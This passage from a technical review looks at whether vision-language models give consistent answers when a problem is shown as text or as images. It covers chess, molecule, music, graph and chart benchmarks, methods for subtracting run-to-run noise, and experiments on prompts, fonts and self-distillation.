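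The graph results are also odd because GPT-5 does much better with both notations than with either one alone. It scores 79.1% from the matrix, 68.4% from the drawing and 99.9% from both, which is one error in 800 questions. If its errors in the two notations were independent, at least one of its separate answers would be right on 93.4% of the questions, so even choosing perfectly between them would probably not reach 99.9%. The smaller GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano follow the same pattern, scoring 78.8% and 76.8% from the matrix, and 99.6% and 99.0% from both.

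Three models of such different sizes would not normally score so similarly on the matrix, so they may share a misunderstanding that the drawing clears up. For example, two of the four graph tasks use arrows, and a model can only tell an arrow's direction from the matrix if it knows whether a 1 means "from row to column" or the reverse. Claude 4.1 Opus scores 97.4% from the matrix alone, so the matrix is usable, but a model may still have to guess this convention, whereas the drawing shows the direction. Accuracies for each of the four tasks would help to test this.

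### Split strings and misread drawings

Tang and colleagues propose a cause of error for each notation. On the text side they blame tokenisation, the splitting of text into tokens. Their example is this molecule:

> Nc1nccc(Oc2cc(F)ccc2F)c1I

Each lower-case "c" is a carbon atom in a ring, and there are 11. Qwen2.5-VL-72B counted only 7 from the text, but from the structure diagram it correctly counted six in one ring and five in the other. The model receives some of the letters merged into tokens such as "cc" or "ccc". This is a plausible cause of the error but doesn't fully explain it, since counting each token containing a "c" as one atom would give 6.

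Tang and colleagues find that such splitting is severe in SMILES and FEN but mild in ABC and matrices, and note that text has a larger advantage where the splitting is mild. This is weak evidence because it comes from only four subjects. Text also has a large advantage wherever the pictures are hard to read, which may well be true of the sheet music.

Tang and colleagues tested the idea on the chess tasks by forcing the tokeniser to give Qwen2.5-VL-72B one token per piece, so that two neighbouring pawns became "P" and "P" instead of "PP". Accuracy went from 54.2% to 54.0%. They suspect that two effects cancelled out: the new tokens were clearer, but the model had learned FEN with the old ones. The result is equally compatible with token splitting having little effect on these tasks. Distinguishing between these explanations would require training a model on the new tokens. *How Reasoning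 Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), a study of training language models to play chess, also found little effect at the outset, when a Qwen2.5 model performed about equally well with FEN, with FEN spaced out to prevent merging, and with a board laid out in typed characters.

On the image side, the proposed cause is misreading. When asked how many paths connect two points in a drawing, Gemma-3-12B answered 4 instead of 2 because it used three connections that weren't there. It answered the same question correctly from the matrix. Tang and colleagues found that such severe errors occur when the edge of an image patch falls near where lines cross. They give an example but report no controlled test. Shifting the drawing by a few pixels would be an easy test, because it would move the patch edges relative to the lines without changing the graph.

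SEAM also examines the final layer of two Qwen2.5-VL models. The vectors for the text, image and combined versions of SEAM items form separate clusters, whereas the clusters for ordinary photographs and their labels mix. As with Cho and Park's audio and image vectors, this separation alone doesn't explain why answers change on particular items.

### Resized, grey and rotated pictures

Tang and colleagues tested three small changes to the pictures on Qwen2.5-VL models, because the gap between text and image might depend on how they drew the items. Accuracy moved by at most 1.6 points when they changed the resolution of the chessboards, 3.1 when they removed the boards' colour, and 1.9 when they turned molecule diagrams upside down.

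They conclude that the models respond mainly to the content of a picture. The tests are too narrow to support that conclusion for SEAM as a whole, because they cover one family of models and leave out sheet music and graphs, the two subjects with the largest gaps between text and image. A larger picture might help a model a lot with 48 bars of music, even though it adds little that the model needs for a chessboard. The tests also measure only accuracy, so they don't show whether individual answers stayed the same.

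### Equal information and equal difficulty

The two versions of a SEAM item usually carry the same information, but there are a few exceptions in chess. Unlike a board picture, a FEN string records castling rights and whether a pawn can be captured *en passant*, a special capture that is legal only immediately after the pawn advances two squares. Tang and colleagues rotate the board picture when Black is to move, to show whose turn it is.

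SEAM acknowledges the missing facts and says that they matter in very few cases. This is believable because which pieces attack which does not depend on castling, and a castling right is rarely worth the three pawns that separate the options in the evaluation task. Problems are most likely in the legal-move task, when one of the four moves is castling or an *en passant* capture. Removing those questions would resolve the concern.

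SEAM doesn't establish that the text and image versions of a problem are equally difficult. To count the Gs in a tune, a reader of ABC notation looks for the letter G, while a reader of sheet music has to work out which line or space each note sits on. A SMILES string shows every carbon as a letter, but a structure diagram usually shows carbons as unlabelled corners where lines meet. In chess, the image can be easier to read, because a bishop and the two pieces it attacks lie on visible diagonals that a reader of FEN has to reconstruct from the string.

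The *Musical Score Understanding Benchmark* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) asks models about complete scores, given as ABC text or as PDF pages. Both forms contain the same music, but bars are easier to find in the ABC text, which numbers every one. The pages print a number only at the start of each line, so a model has to count along the line to find bar 7. GPT-5-mini answered 43.7% of the questions correctly from ABC and 7.3% from the pages, and Claude Sonnet 4 got 42.6% and 22.3%. Dai and colleagues name finding the right bar as one of the two main problems for models that work from the page.

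Difficulty can also differ between two text notations. *MuSP-Bench* (Liessens Dujardin, Yu and Miao, 2026) gave models recorded piano and orchestral performances as lists of notes, with each pitch written either as a name, such as "F3", or as a number. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56.3% with names and 31.9% with numbers. Muse Spark 1.2, a model from Meta, scored 38.2% and 37.8%. So how much changing the notation affects accuracy depends on the model as well as on the notation.

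*Beyond Accuracy: A Geometric Stability Analysis* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) asked six models how large an advantage White had in chess positions, giving each position both as a FEN string and as a prose description that contained everything in the string. GPT-5.1's evaluations of the two versions were within three pawns of each other for 97.4% of positions, compared with only 54.2% for Grok 4.1 Fast. Each model saw each version once, so some of the difference between its two evaluations is random variation that would also appear if it saw the same version twice.

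### Should a model agree across notations it has practised unequally?

Tang and colleagues think a model should, at least in principle, give the same answer to both versions of an item. They argue that a human chemist may prefer the structure diagram but can still work from a SMILES string by sketching the molecule first. A model could likewise translate the item into the notation it handles best and solve it there. Its answers could then agree almost perfectly across versions even if its accuracy were low. SEAM leaves room for this by allowing replies of up to 8,192 tokens and prompting models to reason step by step.

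The comparison with a chemist is an argument without human data behind it, though, because no human control group took SEAM. A strong chess player who has never used FEN would misread some strings, and a pianist might count bars far more reliably in sheet music than in ABC notation. Most people would attribute the chess player's errors to a lack of practice with FEN, not to two separate ways of reasoning about chess.

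Models have certainly had more practice with some notations than with others. *ChessQA* (2025), a benchmark of chess understanding, notes that FEN is so common online that models' training data almost certainly includes it. Even within FEN, familiarity seems to matter. Hu and colleagues took positions without pawns and rotated the board by half a turn, which leaves the value of the position essentially unchanged but puts pieces on unusual squares. No model's evaluations of the original and rotated positions were within three pawns of each other in more than 10.6% of pairs. The six models refused to evaluate 355 of the original positions and 1,367 of the rotated ones, out of 3,000 each. The stated reason for 818 of the refusals after rotation was that one side had more than one king, although every FEN string contained exactly one king of each colour.

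Hua and colleagues offer some evidence that a model's gap between text and image accuracy is not one general trait. They compared eight models' results on SEAM and on their own test, which replaces words with pictures of the things they name. Accuracy on the two tests was strongly correlated, at 0.81 for text and 0.91 for images, but the size of the gap was not (−0.03). Eight models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the result is consistent with the gap depending on the particular notations and kinds of picture used.

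If GPT-5 gives one answer to a question from the matrix and another from the drawing, at least one is wrong, and users couldn't have predicted the disagreement from its score on matrices. The cause of the disagreement makes no difference to them, so it is fair to require agreement when judging whether an answer can be relied on. Agreement is weaker evidence about reasoning, because SEAM doesn't distinguish a model that reasons differently about a drawing from one that misread it.

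SEAM would benefit from a reading check like the one in REST. Van Sprang and colleagues asked models for the state of the board in their own chess test. SEAM could similarly require models to give the FEN string of a board or the matrix of a drawing, then compare answers only on items that the model had converted correctly. If a model still changed its answer on those items, practice at reading the notation would be unlikely to fix the problem.

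### Results for models of 2026

SEAM's official leaderboard listed the same 21 models as the paper in September 2025, with GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus among the newest. As of August 2026, the public code repository showed no results for 2026 models. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes SEAM among its tests of spatial reasoning, but it scores multiple-choice questions by accuracy alone and so omits the measurement that distinguishes SEAM from an ordinary benchmark.

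The nearest evidence on a newer model comes from MuSP-Bench, which tests music. On the 180 questions that require the score, GPT-5.6 Sol got 51.7% right from ABC notation and 27.2% from images of the pages. Most of these questions have open answers, so the figures are not comparable with GPT-5's on SEAM, but sheet music was clearly still hard to read in 2026. On 48 questions about a piece's composer or title, GPT-5.6 Sol did better from images (58.3%) than from ABC (35.4%). Liessens Dujardin and colleagues report only accuracy, not how often the model gave the same answer from both formats.

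## Repeated inputs and redrawn charts: how much disagreement is noise

Some of the disagreement between a model's answers to the text and image versions of a problem is noise that would also appear if the same version were run again. To measure how much, researchers have to repeat identical inputs as well as vary the format.

### Ninety-six inputs, answered twice

*CrossProjection* (Li, Lin et al., 2026) tests vision-language models on architectural drawings. A floor plan and a section (a view of the building as if cut open) show the same room very differently, and many questions ask a model to find an object shown in one drawing in a second drawing.

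To test reliability, they built 16 pairs of multiple-choice questions. Both questions in a pair use the same target drawing and the same candidates, but a different object is marked in the reference drawing, so the right answer differs too. Each question has three versions: the original, one with recoloured candidates and one with reordered options. This gives 16 × 2 × 3 = 96 inputs. Five models answered all of them in two rounds, at high reasoning effort and with each service's default sampling settings. The results for GPT-5.6 Terra were:

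| | Right in round 2 | Wrong in round 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Right in round 1** | 36 | 10 | **46** |
| **Wrong in round 1** | 10 | 40 | **50** |
| **Total** | **46** | **50** | **96** |

Terra scored 46 out of 96 in both rounds, but 20 of its answers (21%) changed between right and wrong, ten in each direction. It was right in both rounds on only 36 inputs (37.5%). If round 1 had used text and round 2 images, a reader would probably have blamed the images for these changes.

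The other models were similar, with 7 to 10 answers changing from right to wrong and 6 to 12 from wrong to right. For every model, the answer therefore changed between right and wrong on 14% to 23% of inputs. These counts exclude changes from one wrong answer to another.

The 96 inputs come from only eight buildings, so the rates are rough. They also depend on how difficult each item is for the model. A model with a 50% chance of solving every item would switch between right and wrong on half of its repeats, while a model that always solves half the items and never solves the rest would have the same accuracy but never switch. GPT-5.6 Sol never switched on one pair of questions about two nearly mirrored bedrooms. It chose the same bedroom in all 12 responses, so it was always right on one question and always wrong on the other.

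### Subtracting the noise

Suppose a model solves an item with probability p in one form and q in the other, and that all runs are independent. One answer in each form will differ in correctness when one is right and the other wrong, which has probability

> between forms: p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

Two runs of the first form differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs of the second with probability 2q(1 − q). The average of these is

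> within forms: p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) = p + q − p² − q²

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves

> between − within = p² + q² − 2pq = (p − q)²

The result is zero if the form makes no difference to the chance of success, however noisy the answers are.

If a model solves an item 90% of the time as text and 60% of the time as an image, the two forms disagree with probability 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 42%. Two text runs disagree 18% of the time and two image runs 48%, an average of 33%. Most of the raw disagreement would therefore have appeared without a change of form. Subtracting the average leaves a corrected disagreement of 42% − 33% = 9%. This is the square of the difference in accuracy between the forms, so its square root gives the 30-point effect of the form.

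Over a whole benchmark, the corrected disagreement is the average of (p − q)² across items. It can detect differences between text and image versions that cancel out in the overall accuracies. Suppose the model has a 90% chance of answering half the items correctly as text and a 60% chance as images, and the reverse for the other half. Accuracy is 75% in both forms, but the corrected disagreement is 9%. If every item instead has a 75% chance in both forms, accuracy is still 75% and the corrected disagreement is zero.

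Repeating only the text version or only the image version is not enough when one is noisier than the other. In the example, subtracting only the text rate gives 42% − 18% = 24%, while subtracting only the image rate gives 42% − 48% = −6%.

### Two forms with two runs each

The smallest general design therefore has four answers per item, two in each form. The subtraction can then be done item by item, and it reduces to a simple score:

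- 1 if the model is right both times in one form and wrong both times in the other
- −½ if it is right exactly once in each form
- 0 in every other case

The average score is an unbiased estimate of the average (p − q)². The negative score offsets the 1s that some items get by luck. An item with a 50% chance of a correct answer in both forms gets a 1 with probability 1/8 and a −½ with probability 1/4, so its average score is 0.

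Suppose 1,000 items all have the 90% and 60% chances above. About 133 of them will score 1 and about 86 will score −½, so the average score will be about (133 − 43) ÷ 1,000 = 9%. The spread of the item scores gives a 95% confidence interval of about 6.6% to 11.4%. With 150 items, the interval would be about 3% to 15%, so a small benchmark can detect an effect of this size but can't measure it precisely.

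This interval is paired because the four answers to an item stay together and the item's difficulty affects both forms. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows how much pairing and repetition help when comparing two models. On a set of 164 programming problems with accuracy near 50%, an unpaired test needs a difference of about 11 points for significance. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing combined with averaging repeated answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. Where several items share a source, the source should be the unit of resampling. Li and colleagues, for example, resample whole buildings for their main confidence intervals.

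If a study has already run each form once, it can get the same correction with fewer runs by repeating only the discordant items, once in each form. The estimate is the number of items that differ again in the same direction, minus the number that differ in the opposite direction, divided by all the items in the study. Items that matched in the first run don't need repeating because they add nothing to this estimate. For GPT-5-mini's text and picture answers to the equation puzzles in REST, this would mean repeating at most six puzzles.

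### Shuffled evidence with a same-order control

Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) use a similar control in *Same Evidence, Different Answer* to study input order. Their audit, Facet-Probe, shuffles answer options, passages of evidence, retrieved documents, images, or mixtures of text and images. Order should not matter for these items, and for sets of images the researchers removed questions that refer to a position, such as "the second image".

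A model answers each item in six different orders, and the item counts as a flip if any of the six answers differs from the others. As a control, the model answers the item six times in its original order. The difference between the two flip rates estimates how much instability comes from the order. These are results for two Gemini models at temperature 0:

| Shuffled material | Model | Same order six times | Six different orders | Difference |
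|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical images | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3% | 10% | 7 points |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 14% | 4 points |
| Medical evidence passages | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 20% | 9 points |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 15% | 21% | 6 points |

Order has an effect in all four rows, but repeating one order produced about 70% as many flips as shuffling did for Gemini 3 Flash. Without the repeated-order control, a reader would attribute the whole 14% or 21% to order.

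The control covers only the two Gemini models. Across all 18 models in the audit, average flip rates range from 24% for image order to 50% for mixtures of text and images, and these figures include an unknown amount of noise. The control also repeats only the original order, so it would understate the noise if other orders were noisier.

A flip rate over six answers isn't comparable with disagreement between two. If one of the six answers differs from the rest, 5 of the 15 possible pairs disagree, and if the answers split three and three, 9 of the 15 do. The same-order flip rates of 3% to 15% therefore correspond to roughly 1% to 9% disagreement between two runs, if each unstable item has only two different answers.

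### What a single run at temperature 0 can show

Even at temperature 0, which should make answers repeatable, a model on a shared server can answer the same input differently. The batch of requests and the hardware can slightly alter the computed probabilities, which can reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens. According to *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, the remaining variation is limited to the few items where a model gives two options nearly equal probability. Reasoning models vary most, since an early difference can grow over a long chain of thought. Some don't offer temperature 0, so Paruchuri and colleagues had to omit the setting for Anthropic's and OpenAI's reasoning models.

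The amount of noise also differs greatly between models, so a rate measured on one model can't be applied to another. *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* (2026) tested models that choose actions from images and found that the rate of self-disagreement on the identical image was 0% for MiniCPM-V 4.5, 2.1% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and 79.2% for Kimi K3. Kimi K3's answers varied so much that the test could not show that they depended on the image.

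For a model behind a commercial interface, a single run at temperature 0 is therefore good evidence of inconsistency between versions of a problem only when the disagreement is well above what repeating identical inputs would plausibly produce. Disagreement on a few percent of items could be entirely noise. Single runs at default settings need even more caution, because Terra changed between right and wrong on 21% of identical inputs.

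If a model runs locally and repeats its answers exactly, there is no noise to subtract and one run per form is enough. But temperature 0 can make a tiny effect look large. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 51% from text and 49% from a picture, with the rest on one wrong option. At temperature 0 it is always right from text and always wrong from the picture, so the item is fully discordant. If the model instead samples from these probabilities, its success rates differ by only two percentage points. Running the same items at a higher temperature, or recording the option probabilities, would distinguish such near-ties from items where the form has a large effect.

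Noise still produces wrong answers, so uncorrected joint accuracy remains the right measure for users. The narrower claim that switching between text and image caused the failures requires correcting for noise.

### Charts redrawn from the same data

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, vary only how a chart looks. Their program draws each chart eight times from the same data, changing features such as the colours, font, gridlines and plotting software (Matplotlib or Plotly), so the right answer to a question about the data stays the same. Three small open models, run at temperature 0, answered questions about 1,050 charts of seven kinds, including bar, pie and scatter charts.

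The effect of one style factor was measured by comparing the answers to pairs of drawings of the same chart. The cross-level rate is the share of pairs with different answers when the two drawings differ in that factor. The within-level rate is the same share when the two drawings match in that factor.

| Style factor | Cross-level | Within-level | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
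| Plotting library | 45.7% | 35.5% | 10.2 points | 8.4 to 12.0 |
| Bar labels | 42.6% | 38.3% | 4.3 points | 2.5 to 6.0 |
| Bar orientation | 41.5% | 39.6% | 1.9 points | 0.1 to 3.6 |

For the other 11 factors, the interval includes zero. Khanbayov and Kurban call the within-level rate a noise floor, but they report that decoding at temperature 0 added no variation, so the rate does not reflect variation between repeated runs. Two drawings from the same library still differ in colours, font and other features, so nearly all of the 35.5% must come from these differences in style.

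The difference between the rates follows the same algebra as before, but p and q are now the chances of a given answer when the other style features vary at random. If a question has only two possible answers, a difference of 10.2 points means that changing the library typically shifts the chance of each answer by about 32 points.

Khanbayov and Kurban conclude that which factors vary matters more than how many. The library clearly has the largest individual effect, but a small individual effect does not show that a factor is harmless. Suppose a model reads a chart correctly if it has both gridlines and a dark background, or neither, and fails if it has only one. Each factor would then make no difference on average, although together they decide the answer. Changing one factor at a time with all the others fixed would reveal such combinations.

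Khanbayov and Kurban's work also shows why researchers should check that the forms they compare differ. In an earlier version, a space in a folder name stopped Plotly from exporting images, so the program drew every chart in Matplotlib. The fault reversed one of the main results. They discovered it only when they tried to calculate the effect of the library and found no charts drawn in both.

### When agreement predicts a correct answer

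If a model gives the same answer to most redrawings of a chart, that answer is more likely to be right. Here a chart counts as solved if more than half of the eight answers are right.

| Answers that agree | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | InternVL2-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 8 | 47.2% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
| 6 of 8 | 57.8% | 54.5% | 68.1% |
| 7 of 8 | 81.0% | 80.0% | 85.6% |
| 8 of 8 | 90.5% | 86.1% | 92.3% |

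The models solved almost no charts on which four or fewer answers matched, largely because a chart counts as solved only if at least five answers are right. This definition also gives agreement an advantage in Khanbayov and Kurban's comparison with token probabilities, where agreement predicted correctness better for two models and about equally well for the third.

Redrawing a chart was also more useful than sampling repeated answers to the same drawing. Taking the most common answer (or the median, for numbers) over eight redrawings gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B an accuracy of 70.1%. A vote over eight sampled answers to one drawing gave 64.4%, no better than a single answer. One likely reason is that a misreading caused by a particular style tends to recur each time the model sees that drawing, so repeats can't correct it.

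Agreement is a reliable sign of correctness only if a model's errors are spread over different answers. Khanbayov and Kurban measure this spread as

> L = probability of any wrong answer ÷ probability of the most common wrong answer

If the most common answer is wrong, its share can't exceed 1/L, so an answer with a larger share must be right. When errors divide equally between two wrong answers, L is 2 and any answer given more than half the time is right. When all errors are the same, L is 1 and even a unanimous answer can be wrong.

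Among charts where the most common answer was wrong, the median L was between 1.33 and 1.50, depending on the model. That suggests a threshold of 67% to 75% agreement, but that threshold isn't safe because L was exactly 1 for 27% to 31% of these charts. A user also can't calculate L for a new chart without knowing the right answer.

Training a model to agree with itself can make it less accurate. Khanbayov and Kurban fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on its own most common answers, without checking whether they were right. In all five runs, agreement rose on kinds of chart left out of the training, while the accuracy of the most common answer fell by 10 to 27 points.

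Redrawing a chart cannot expose a misreading that is the same in every style. In a follow-up, *Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) therefore edit the data as well. Suppose a model reads every value 10 too high, so it reports 40 for a bar of 30. If the researchers double the data, the model reports 70 for the new bar of 60, but doubling its first answer gives 80. The mismatch reveals an error without an answer key. A model that reads every value 20% too high would pass this test, but adding a constant to the data would expose it.

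## Five ways of showing a model the same text

Besides choosing how a picture looks, researchers have to decide where to put the instruction and whether the model should copy out the text first. Kaiser Sun and colleagues varied these choices in *Reading, Not Thinking* (March 2026, later revised). These choices can make the same model look almost perfectly stable or extremely unstable.

### What the five modes compare

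The researchers tested GPT-5.2 and six open models on seven benchmarks. Five of these exist only as text, so the researchers rendered them as images of black text on white. These five are MMLU and ARC, which REST also uses, plus GPQA (graduate-level science questions), GSM8K (school math word problems) and HumanEval (programming tasks). The other two ask about real documents, research papers in QASPER and Wikipedia articles in SQuAD.

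| Mode | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Text | Problem and instruction, both typed |
| Image | One picture with the problem and the instruction |
| Instruction plus image | A picture of the problem, with a typed instruction |
| One pass | A picture, with a typed request to copy out the text and then solve the problem |
| Two passes | A picture with a request only to copy out the text, then the transcript as a new typed problem |

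Comparing text with image shows the overall effect of changing the form. Comparing the image alone with the image plus a typed instruction shows whether typing the instruction matters. If a model does badly from the image but well in two passes, where it transcribes the problem before solving it, then it can read the picture and solve the problem but has trouble solving directly from the picture. Text and two passes should give similar scores if the transcript is accurate, because the model solves a typed problem in both.

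These are the scores on the 1,319 word problems of GSM8K.

| Model | Text | Image | Instruction plus image | One pass | Two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8% | 96.5% | 85.1% | 77.9% | 68.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3% | 95.3% | 95.2% | 95.6% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1% | 94.9% | 4.5% | 66.4% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 30.7% | 39.6% | 56.9% | 94.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0% | 42.5% | 49.5% | 73.9% | 87.9% |
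| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5% | 24.8% | 20.2% | 20.1% | 20.2% |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8% | 8.1% | 4.9% | 75.9% | 55.1% |

Qwen3-VL-8B scores 63 points lower when the problem is shown as an image instead of text, but it recovers all 63 points when it solves the problem from its own transcript of the image. Poor reading therefore can't explain the loss.

Qwen2.5-VL-32B has almost the same accuracy from text and from images, and must solve at least 90% of the problems in both forms. But it scores 4.5% when the instruction is also typed beside the picture, so its joint accuracy over the three modes is at most 4.5%. The typed text tells the model to follow the instruction in the image and repeats the request to put only the final answer between two tags. On MMLU, the same change raised the model's score from 73.8% to 75.5%. Even Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model, solves 30.7% of the word problems from images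 with almost no written working, so skipping the working is unlikely to explain the 4.5% score. The model may have given many answers in a format that the scoring program could not read.

GPT-5.2's accuracy from images is within 1.4 points of its accuracy from text on all five rendered benchmarks. But its accuracy on GSM8K falls to 68.2% in two passes, where it first transcribes the image and then solves the problem from its transcript. Misreading is an unlikely cause, since the model solves 96.5% of the same problems directly from the images. InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B do much better from their own transcripts than from the original typed problems. Two typed versions of a problem can give very different scores, so differences of this size aren't specific to images.

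Scoring can also create large differences. An earlier version of the paper reported one-pass scores of 0% on GSM8K for InternVL3-8B, Pixtral-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and Sun and colleagues wrote that this mode failed catastrophically. In the revised version, the three models score between 66% and 76%. The zeros probably came from answers that were cut off or that the scoring program missed.

### Shorter answers from images

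Sun and colleagues argue that image input makes models skip the written steps they would normally use. In their example, Qwen3-VL-8B has to work out how fast a hiker must walk the rest of a trail to reach a certain average speed. When the problem is typed, the model writes 593 characters of working and correctly answers 6 miles per hour, but when the problem is an image, it writes only "12" between the answer tags.

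The researchers report that answers to images were 5 to 19 times shorter than answers to text. This range matches the averages for two models. Pixtral-12B averaged 115 characters for text and 23 for images, and Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 618 for text and 32 for images. The revised paper also counts words for two models.

| Model and benchmark | Words, text | Words, image | Accuracy, text | Accuracy, image |
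|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, GSM8K | 121.5 | 3.7 | 93.6% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, MMLU | 38.7 | 7.7 | 78.4% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, ARC | 8.7 | 3.5 | 91.7% | 91.0% |
| InternVL3-8B, GSM8K | 131.4 | 142.0 | 78.0% | 42.5% |
| InternVL3-8B, MMLU | 4.8 | 122.3 | 59.8% | 33.9% |
| InternVL3-8B, ARC | 13.1 | 2.4 | 92.2% | 90.3% |

Qwen3-VL-8B fits the explanation well. It loses the most accuracy on GSM8K, where problems take several steps, and almost none on ARC, where it writes little even for typed questions. InternVL3-8B doesn't fit, because it loses 35 points on GSM8K even though its answers to images are slightly longer than its answers to text.

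On MMLU, InternVL3-8B often copies out the text in the picture before answering, which makes its answers longer without adding any reasoning. The typed prompt also asks for just the letter of the correct answer, an instruction the picture leaves out. Length is a poor measure of reasoning in any case. Qwen3-VL-8B averages 521 words when it gets a typed GSM8K problem wrong and 94 when it gets one right, presumably because it writes more on hard problems.

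The GSM8K prompt includes an instruction to enclose "only the final answer" in tags but none to show working, so a model could take it as a request for a bare answer. This may be why Pixtral-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B do so badly even on typed problems. In REST, where every prompt includes an instruction to reason step by step, van Sprang and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B solved 84.4% of similar word problems as text and 82.1% as pictures. The prompt therefore seems to affect this model's accuracy far more than showing the problem as a picture does.

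Sun and colleagues tested the effect of adding "Please think step-by-step" to the image. On GSM8K, accuracy from images rose from 30.7% to 87.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B, from 8.1% to 73.2% for Pixtral-12B and from 42.5% to 70.6% for InternVL3-8B. The new runs also differed in rendering and decoding, so the added sentence may not account for the whole gain. The researchers compared these scores with those from typed prompts that lacked the sentence. Adding it to both forms would show how much of the gap between image and text accuracy remains.

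Shi's experiments suggest that written steps also help by putting the contents of the picture into words. Two models trained to reason before answering, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, quoted the evidence in 87% and 88% of their reasoning traces. When Shi made them skip the reasoning, the advantage of answering from their own transcript over answering from the picture grew from −1.5 to 11.2 points for the first model and from 6.0 to 13.1 for the second. A transcript they had written without seeing the question recovered 71% and 65% of the benefit of reasoning. Shi's questions depend mainly on finding facts in a passage. A worked solution to a pictured GSM8K problem both copies out the numbers and calculates with them, so the gains on GSM8K do not show which of the two helps.

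### Sorting 5,245 errors

Sun and colleagues also sorted 5,245 wrong answers by type. GPT-5.2 proposed the types, and people reviewed each proposal and grouped the results into broad categories such as calculation, factual recall and format. In an earlier count of 4,195 errors, calculation mistakes made up 16.7% of the errors from images and 11.1% of those from text. The shares of factual and reasoning mistakes hardly differed between the two. Sun and colleagues concluded that image input leaves a model's knowledge and logic intact but suppresses the working that would catch arithmetic slips.

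The shares are weak evidence for this. Qwen3-VL-8B missed about 85 GSM8K problems as text and 914 as images, so a sample of image errors is likely to contain more arithmetic problems. When the researchers compared text and image errors within the same model and benchmark, the difference in calculation mistakes was no longer significant, but the differences in format mistakes and incomplete answers were significant.

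An unchanged share of factual mistakes among the errors doesn't show that knowledge is unaffected either. On MMLU, Qwen3-VL-8B's error rate rises from 21.6% with text to 29.0% with images. If the share stays the same, factual mistakes become about a third more frequent. The error labels are also uncertain. In a check of 50 errors, GPT-5.2 and the human annotators chose the same category only 75% of the time.

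### Training a model on its own typed solutions

To restore the missing steps, Sun and colleagues used self-distillation, which trains a model on its own output. They had a model solve typed problems, kept the solutions with correct final answers, and trained the model to write the same solutions when it saw pictures of the problems. They used about 7,000 examples from either GSM8K or MMLU. They kept the visual encoder fixed and trained only a small set of weights added to the language model. Training took two to three hours on one graphics processor.

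Training on GSM8K raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the test problems from 30.7% to 92.7% when they were shown as images, and from 93.6% to 94.1% when they were given as text. The share of problems it solved in both forms rose by at least 56 points, from at most 30.7% to at least 86.8%. Training on MMLU instead reduced the gap between text and image accuracy on GSM8K from 62.9 points to 8.6, which suggests that the model had learned more than how to answer one kind of question.

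Qwen3-VL-8B's answers to GSM8K problems shown as images also grew from about 4 words to 110, almost as long as its answers to typed ones. For InternVL3-8B, training on GSM8K reduced the gap between typed and image versions of those problems from 35.5 points to 0.2, but its answers to images grew only from 142 words to 147, so the training must have improved something other than length, perhaps how well the model uses what it reads.

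The researchers also tried training only the visual encoder, with the language model fixed. That raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on images to 85.3%, so changing either part can recover most of the lost accuracy. The gains therefore don't show where the loss comes from, or that missing steps caused it. Sun and colleagues describe their evidence as not fully causal.

Including solutions with wrong final answers had little effect, lowering accuracy on images by about one point. In Khanbayov and Kurban's chart experiment, by contrast, training a model on its own unchecked answers made it less accurate. One likely reason for the difference is that Qwen3-VL-8B already solved 93.6% of the typed problems, so few of its unchecked solutions were wrong.

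### The dispute over fonts

Sun and colleagues rendered the text in an ordinary font, in inverted colours, in a monospaced font and in a handwriting font called Priestacy. The choice changed accuracy by up to 38 points (47 in an earlier version), and the handwriting font caused the largest losses. In REST+, the font made little difference. Sun and colleagues suggest that the results differ because they measured accuracy, while van Sprang and colleagues measured consistency.

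This explanation doesn't work, because van Sprang and colleagues also measured accuracy and found little effect there either. A large effect on accuracy would also lower agreement, since if a model's accuracy differs by 38 points between two fonts, its answers can agree on at most 62% of questions.

The choice of fonts is a better explanation. REST+ used DejaVu Sans, Courier New and a font listed only as "Cursive". Both studies found that ordinary printed fonts do little harm, and they differ only on fonts that imitate handwriting. "Cursive" is usually a generic name that software replaces with an installed font, so the letters may have been much tidier than Priestacy's. REST+ also used only MMLU questions and asked for step-by-step reasoning, whereas Sun and colleagues included word problems and didn't ask for steps. If an unusual font makes a model less likely to write out its working,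 the prompts in REST+ could have hidden the effect.

Handwriting could also lower accuracy because it is harder to read. To test this, Sun and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B transcribe 50 handwritten items from each of three benchmarks. The models misread only 0.9% to 6.1% of the words, and they were not significantly more likely to answer an item incorrectly when they misread more of its words. But in five of the six combinations of model and benchmark, accuracy was higher on the handwritten sample than on the full benchmark in the ordinary font. Only InternVL3-8B on ARC did worse, with 68% against 90.3%. We can therefore learn little from this check about why handwriting lowers accuracy in other cases. Testing all the fonts from both studies on the same questions, with and without a request for steps, would settle most of the dispute.

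### Images of real documents

On questions about research papers, most models did better with images of the pages than with typed text. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because real pages resemble the documents in the models' training data. They also rendered the typed papers as plain images, which can be used to test this idea.

| Model | Typed text | Real pages | Plain rendering |
|---|---|---|---|
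| GPT-5.2 | 51.9% | 77.3% | 70.9% |
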